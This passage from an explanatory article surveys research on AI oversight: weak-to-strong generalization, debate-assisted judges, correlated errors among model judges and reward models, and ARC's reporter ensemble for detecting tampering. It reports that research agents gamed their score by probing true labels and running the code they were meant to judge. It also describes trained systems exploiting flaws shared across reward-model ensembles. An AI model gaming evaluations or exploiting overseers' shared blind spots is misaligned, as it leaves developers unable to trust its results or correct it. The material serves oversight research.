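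Charikar and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the supervisor with the smallest difference between its own error and the misfit. Developers can measure misfit without true labels, but they need true labels or some other estimate for the supervisor's error. The researchers also ask how to obtain supervisors whose labels a strong model fits badly. This is close to asking for an overseer that is hard to simulate, although misfit measures only what the student fails to learn, whatever the reason. A large misfit alone doesn't make a supervisor a good choice, because a supervisor that is wrong most of the time can also have one.

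In their experiments, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. The theorem applies most naturally when developers train only a network's last layer, because the functions the student can learn then form the kind of set the theorem requires. A large network trained in all its layers on enough data might fit the supervisor's labels almost perfectly. The misfit would then be close to zero, and the theorem would guarantee almost no gain.

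Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the relationship to other measures of error. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that earlier analyses ignored the statistical dependence between student and supervisor that training creates. They also often assumed that the student could represent the truth, without explaining why it usually has to be larger than its supervisor. With a leftover term ε, the inequality becomes

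student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

and the paper derives an expression for ε. If the misfit is 0.05 and ε is 0.06, the inequality no longer guarantees any improvement. Disagreement with the supervisor is therefore a sign of a better student only when ε is small.

### Supervisors assisted by debate

AI assistance can also strengthen a supervisor while the student stays the same. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two auxiliary models debate for several rounds whether an answer to a science question is correct. The weak supervisor reads both final explanations before it labels the answer, and the student trains on those labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also combine scalable oversight with weak-to-strong generalization and report that debate helps.

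These experiments test something close to the proposal for an amplified overseer, but both explanations predict a better student. Debate could lower the number of wrong labels while the student still copies the same share of them. It could also change which mistakes the student can learn. If the student never sees the arguments, a mistake caused by one debater's unlucky wording will look random to it, and training will tend to remove it. But if the supervisor makes a mistake whenever a certain kind of argument is available, the mistake will be predictable from the question, and the student can learn it. To show which of these happens, experiments would need to measure the share of avoidable mistakes the student copies with and without debate.

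*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests how well debate keeps an AI judge reliable while a model trains with reinforcement learning on the judge's rewards. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. They then compared training with one speech from a single debater, with a second speech in which an opponent replied, and with a third in which the first debater answered the reply. The judge's verdicts stayed most reliable with three speeches and least reliable with one, and accuracy on held-out questions followed the same order. In preliminary runs with an unweakened judge, the third speech gave no advantage because the judge was already reliable.

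With two speeches, the weakened judge was much less accurate than the standard one. So a stronger judge gave the model less to exploit under the same procedure, though this again shows only that its verdicts were more accurate, not whether its remaining mistakes were harder to predict.

A judge can also be too weak to benefit from debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that, on code and logic problems, debate beat the alternatives only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 was above that level when judging Opus 4.6, as was Gemini 3 Flash when judging Gemini 3.1 Pro. Extra speeches may therefore help most when a judge can't solve the problem but can still follow the arguments.

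### Keeping the supervisor and changing the training

Other recent work keeps the supervisor unchanged and trains the student to rely on it less. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model decides whether to use the weak labels. The method worked in all of the paper's experiments, but the paper acknowledges that its strong and weak models differ only in size.

The largest reported gains come from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods. The students had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, a version of the task on which OpenAI's students had done worst. The supervisor had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. One of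 those methods trained the student to write critiques that help the supervisor, so this form of assistance recovered little of the gap. After a further five days, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97.

Several of the agents' methods estimate where the supervisor is probably wrong. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78, takes the strong model's opinion before any training as a starting point and estimates the supervisor's error rates from features such as its confidence. It then uses Bayes' rule to correct each label. Suppose the strong model gives reply B a 20 per cent chance of being better, and the supervisor chooses B. Suppose also that on questions like this one the supervisor chooses B 60 per cent of the time when B is better and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't. The chance that B is better is then

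0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 27%

and the student trains on that figure instead of on the supervisor's choice. This is a model of the supervisor's mistakes, but the method uses it to remove the mistakes from the training data, whereas an overseer simulator uses one to reproduce them.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, first searches the strong model's internal activity, without labels, for a direction that seems to track the right answer. It then trains mostly on examples where this direction and the supervisor agree. Finally, it adjusts the student to give confident answers that reverse when the two replies are swapped. These steps depend on the strong model's own judgments being accurate.

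The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, the latter about twice the best human-tuned method's score. The second method tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code, where the strong model's untrained opinions were much less reliable. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, results improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's opinions too crudely.

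The agents also gamed the score. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and some worked out true labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and others ran the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but unlimited submissions still let a method fit the particular test. The results on mathematics and code are therefore better evidence than the score of 0.97.

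### Copying a mistake without simulating the supervisor

None of these experiments shows that a student which repeats its supervisor's errors contains a model of the supervisor. When the supervisor is wrong about the longest questions, a student only has to learn to give the opposite answer to long questions, which is a rule about questions, like the separate corrections in the hybrid reporter described earlier. In the experiment that stated the supervisor's answer in the question, the student could repeat that answer. With the science classifiers, the student could reproduce the supervisor's calculation, but only because the researchers had given it every feature the supervisor used.

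Researchers could test whether a student had learned a few corrections or was simulating its supervisor by giving it kinds of question that were missing from training, on which the supervisor makes new mistakes. A student that simulated its supervisor would repeat many more of these mistakes than one that had learned a few corrections, which would repeat only those that the questions' difficulty would cause anyway.

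Some evidence suggests that training on flawed labels makes the truth easier to find inside the student. Burns and colleagues used true labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the internal activity of strong models. It was 72 per cent accurate on the original models and 78 per cent on models first trained on a weak supervisor's labels, compared with 82 per cent for full training on true labels. However, the researchers could find the truth this way only because they already knew the right answers, as with the models trained to err when they saw the word "Bob".

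The experiments may also understate how easily future models would simulate people. Language models learn far more about people than about the mistakes of smaller models, so a human overseer's mistakes could be much easier for them to predict. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether their results hold when third graders supervise the strongest available models.

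## Ensembles of supervisors and the errors they share

Developers who can't improve a supervisor can combine several and train the student on their joint verdict. Suppose five supervisors each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

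Real supervisors often make the same mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the questions concern footage from a covered lens, which fools all five supervisors. On the other questions, each is independently right eight times out of nine. Each supervisor is still right 80 per cent of the time, but the majority is right only 89 per cent, and adding more supervisors cannot raise that above 90 per cent.

The vote also changes the mix of mistakes. The covered lens accounts for half of each supervisor's mistakes but about nine-tenths of the majority's. If the other mistakes are scattered at random, a student with enough examples would mostly have ignored them even without the vote, as Burns and colleagues found with randomly flipped labels. In that case, the vote improves the labels much more than it improves the student. It helps the student most when one supervisor has a predictable weakness that the others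 lack.

The same limit applies when supervisors give numbers and the developers average them. If each supervisor's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average of *k* supervisors has an error with variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The second term shrinks as the developers add supervisors, but the first doesn't. With ρ = 0.3, ten supervisors leave 0.3 + 0.07, or 37 per cent, of a single supervisor's variance, and a hundred leave 30.7 per cent. If the errors average zero over all questions, this variance equals the mean of b̄² in the derivation for an overseer pool, which is how much a truthful reporter loses by not copying the pool's average. Ten supervisors with this correlation reduce the variance only as much as 1/0.37, or about 2.7, independent ones would, and this figure is called the *effective number* of supervisors.

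### How alike the models' mistakes are

How much an ensemble of models can achieve therefore depends on how similar their mistakes are. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time agree on at least 81 per cent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

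κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If each model answers a multiple-choice question by drawing an option at random from its own probabilities, c_obs is the chance that both draw the same option, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the same chance for two independent models that give the right answer the same average probabilities as the real ones and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. For example, if both models give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on average and each question has four options, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 0.653. If c_obs is 0.75, κ is then about 0.28. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a negative κ means they agree less.

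An older measure, error consistency, treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they choose different wrong answers. CAPA counts only matching answers as agreement, and it uses the models' probabilities, so it treats a model that is 51 per cent sure of an answer as close to one that is 49 per cent sure.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Mamba models, which have a different architecture, did not seem diverse enough to reverse it. All the questions were multiple choice, so the result may not carry over to longer answers.

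Models that act as judges also favour models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. They measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Accuracy explains some of this, because accurate models resemble one another, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model right 67 per cent of the time, although on the multiple-choice versions the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the Qwen model 41 per cent.

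Shared mistakes can produce this bias even when the judge has no preference, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a model will mark the model's wrong answer correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine language models had an average correlation of 0.39, which by the formula above makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case in the whole test. In about half of these unanimous mistakes, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction", which was the right label for only 16.5 per cent of items. A student could easily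 learn this shared habit.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared leading commercial models with open-weight ones. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two replies, the leading models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. Models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the correlation between two models from Google's Gemini family (0.40). On PKU-SafeRLHF, a second set of comparisons, the leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy.

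| Panel | Effective votes on RewardBench | Effective votes on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Six leading models | 1.88 | 1.96 |
| The same six and five open-weight models | 3.83 | 3.11 |

The mixed panel does better because judges from different groups share fewer errors than judges from the same group. But the number of effective votes measures the judges' independence, not their accuracy, so adding a judge that flipped a coin would also raise it.

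Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of model that scores answers against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they were explicitly warned about its likely weaknesses and used more effort. The paper tested only two decision models, and its data can't show whether the cause was similar training, conventions that the rubric left unstated, or something else.

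### Students with several supervisors

Goel and colleagues also studied how a supervisor's similarity to its student affects training. They paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion and trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors before training, and the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85. It weakened to −0.35 when they controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, so most of the original correlation reflected how much more accurate the supervisor already was than the student.

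Unlike most work in this area, this study allows an estimate of how often a student copies its supervisor's errors. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on true labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9 per cent of the time. Because the tasks were yes-or-no, it repeated the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28 per cent or so. It also correctly answered 42.2 per cent of the questions that only the supervisor could answer, so it had learned something that training on true labels hadn't taught. Goel and colleagues therefore think the usual ceiling, the accuracy of a student trained on true labels, is too low. On average, the student began at 75.1 per cent, reached 82.5 with the supervisor's labels and would have reached 86.3 with true ones. A model that combined the supervisor's knowledge with what true labels bring out would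 have reached 89.2.

These results concern one supervisor at a time. If less similar supervisors make better teachers, a varied group might do better still, and researchers have tried several ways to use that variety.

Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, gave each supervisor a speciality. The supervisors used AlexNet's image features, and the student was a much stronger vision model. In one experiment, the researchers divided 1,000 kinds of object among two, four or eight supervisors, with each of the eight covering 125. The student isn't told which specialist to trust for a given photograph. It first trains on a generalist's labels, then labels the photographs itself. The method picks the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's, trains the student again on the chosen specialists' labels, and repeats the process with narrower specialists. It discards a label when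 the student and the specialist differ too much, for example when the label is not among the student's three most likely answers.

With perfect assignment, each doubling of the number of supervisors raised their combined accuracy by more than 5 percentage points, and assignment by the student achieved about two-thirds of that gain. With eight supervisors and the filter, PGR was more than 15 per cent higher than with a single generalist. On a second set of images, which mixed photographs with sketches and paintings, six supervisors gave gains of 14 to 17 per cent.

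Liu and Alahi measured accuracy and PGR but not copied errors, and their method could let some of those errors through. The student learns from the generalist first. If it picks up one of the generalist's mistakes, it will favour a specialist that makes the same mistake, and the filter will keep the label because the two agree. The experiments covered only images, and the researchers don't know whether the results extend to language.

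Other methods combine supervisors that all answer every question. *Boosting* trains weak models one after another and gives each new model more of the examples that earlier ones got wrong. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, which also tested debate, found that boosting improved the weak labels only marginally. By the third round, a newly trained model was close to 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no task. The paper attributes the small gain to a few difficult examples that were unlike the rest and didn't help on questions that require knowledge. It compared how well supervisors and students performed but didn't count the mistakes they shared.

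Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, adapted boosting to models that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They weight the individual tokens that earlier models got wrong, and give each model a vote of

α = log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(ε_pre/(1 − ε_pre))

where ε is the model's weighted error rate and ε_pre is the error rate of the model they started from. Ordinary boosting for yes-or-no answers requires each model to do better than chance, a standard that makes little sense when there are thousands of possible tokens. Here each model only has to beat the starting model. If the starting model errs on 60 per cent of tokens, a model that errs on 50 per cent gets a vote of 0.41 and one that errs on 40 per cent gets 0.81.

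The weak models train on easy questions with true labels, then label hard questions for the student. Agrawal and colleagues report that the combined supervisors gained up to 4 per cent in accuracy on familiar kinds of question and up to 6 per cent on unfamiliar or harder ones. The students gained less, up to 3.2 and 2.4 per cent respectively. Boosting can make the models' errors differ only where developers have true labels, so it does not protect against a mistake that all of the models begin to make on harder questions.

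In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a student to learn from disagreement among its supervisors. The student predicts a distribution over the opinions that supervisors might hold, expressed as a kind of vote count for each answer. Predicted counts of 2 to 1 and 20 to 10 both imply that two-thirds of supervisors would say "yes", but the second expresses much more confidence in that proportion. Training rewards the student for counts that make the weak models' actual answers likely and penalises misplaced confidence. Cui and colleagues report that this improves the student's performance, but we can't tell from that how many of the weak models' shared mistakes it copied. If every weak model confidently gives the same wrong answer, only the student's own opinion can contradict them.

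Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that comparing supervisors can't expose an error that they all share. Suppose two supervisors say that the diamond was missing for 12 and 14 minutes. The true time could be 13 minutes, with errors of −1 and +1, or 5 minutes, with errors of +7 and +9. The labels are the same in both cases. In general, adding any amount to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged, so no amount of unlabelled data can help. Reweighting the supervisors doesn't remove the shared error either, because the weights add up to one and the combined label therefore contains all of it.

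Li and Cai also extend the earlier result that a student copies only the errors it can express. The weights that give the most accurate combined label can be arbitrarily bad for the student, because they may discard a supervisor whose large errors the student would not have copied. A small number of true labels can correct the weights, and the number needed grows with the number of supervisors, not with the size of the student. In a simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when errors were structured and 0.70 when they were unstructured. The theory covers students that respond linearly to their labels, such as a network in which only the last layer learns, and the experiments were all synthetic.

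### Reward models that agree on a flaw

Training a system against a reward model favors outputs that score highly, so it will find flaws in the reward model that rarely show up in ordinary data. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether an ensemble of reward models prevents this. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of training text. For each task, they then trained each language model as a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models of each size.

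On data like their training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. They disagreed much more about which outputs were best. When two reward models with different original training each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time. This suggests that an ensemble could help, since a flaw in one model would show up as a disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five by having them choose among a model's candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared the winners with the original model's output:

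| Reward model | Share of summaries preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models, same original training | 87.3% |
| Five models, different original training | 90% |

Reinforcement learning put more pressure on the ensembles, and the trained systems still learned to exploit them through changes that every member rewarded. In the preference data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists, but the figure rose to roughly half when a system was trained to be helpful against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original text. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a system for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids errors by saying less.

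A shared flaw can start with a small pattern in the training data. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, and every reward model extended that preference to lengths no rater had seen. An ensemble's uncertainty estimates tend to flag cases near the border between good and bad answers, but to be too low far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction.

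No method of combining the scores removes an error that all the reward models share. If four models give an answer −1 and one gives it 3 because of a flaw the others don't have, the average is −0.2 and the minimum is −1, so either method rejects the answer when a typical answer scores 0. If all five share a flaw and score an answer at 2, the average and the minimum are both 2, so either method favors it. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between methods, with the minimum worse overall.

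Shared errors also affect the evaluation. The larger reward model that judged the outputs was trained on the same preference data. Google's PaLM 2, a second evaluator that hadn't seen those data, detected more exploitation after reinforcement learning. An earlier study by Coste and colleagues was more optimistic about ensembles, but it used synthetic preference labels, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human ones.

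Language models acting as judges have the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the model trained with four judges eventually became less accurate, and it appears to have found strategies that worked on all of them. None of these studies counted copied errors individually, as weak-to-strong experiments can. Eisenstein and colleagues did identify which flaws the trained systems exploited, which could not have been learned from accuracy alone.

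### An alarm from any reporter

ARC suggests an ensemble of reporters rather than supervisors, as part of its plan for handling a powerful AI at short notice. Developers would train many reporters on the same predictor, with different penalties, architectures and training data, and would treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter's output indicates that the plan involves tampering.

A majority vote would be a poor choice here. Suppose there are nine reporters, that each recognises 30 per cent of tampering, and that each wrongly reports tampering in 1 per cent of honest plans. If their answers are independent:

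| Rule | Tampering detected | False alarms on honest plans |
|---|---|---|
| One reporter | 30% | 1% |
| Majority of nine | 10% | almost none |
| Any of nine | 96% | 8.6% |

Voting strengthens whatever most members already do, so it improves supervisors that are usually right and makes detection worse when most reporters usually miss the tampering.

ARC trusts a lone dissenter because it expects a faulty reporter to miss tampering more often than to report it falsely. A reporter that did well in training and fails later has probably learned to simulate people, so it would err by reporting that all is well. If one reporter describes tampering that a person wouldn't have suspected, it may be the only one translating what the predictor knows. The rule also lets developers try risky training ideas, because a change that accidentally produces a simulator spoils only one reporter. ARC adds that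 the argument fails if developers train any reporter to give alarming answers, or to differ from the others just to be different, since its alarms would then carry little information.

The harm from false alarms depends on how they are handled. If one plan in 1,000 involves tampering, the nine reporters raise about 90 false alarms for each real one, which is a heavy burden if a person has to investigate them all. If the SmartVault instead moves on to another plan, the owner loses about one good plan in twelve. The more the reporters' errors overlap, the less tampering they detect and the fewer good plans they flag. If all nine raised false alarms on the same plans, the false alarm rate would stay at 1 per cent.

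The shared misses matter more because the SmartVault searches for plans that no reporter flags. In the earlier example, a search finds ten plans to guard the diamond and ten to steal it and fake the picture. With nine independent reporters, on average 9.1 of the honest plans and 0.4 of the thefts pass, so about 4 per cent of the approved plans are thefts. If one of the ten thefts uses a method that none of the reporters can detect, that share rises to 13 per cent. Reporters that learned from the same overseer's labels are likely to miss the same methods, which is one reason to vary the labellers, as ARC suggests.

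The rule resembles taking the minimum of several reward models, the method that Eisenstein and colleagues found worse overall. But their ensemble supplied the training signal, so the system in training could adapt to it over thousands of steps. ARC's reporters judge finished plans, and their alarms don't affect training unless developers use them for it. ARC thought its whole set of practical measures might plausibly work where the task is to match the predictor's concepts to human ones. It thought they would almost certainly break down in models large enough to search for strategies of their own.
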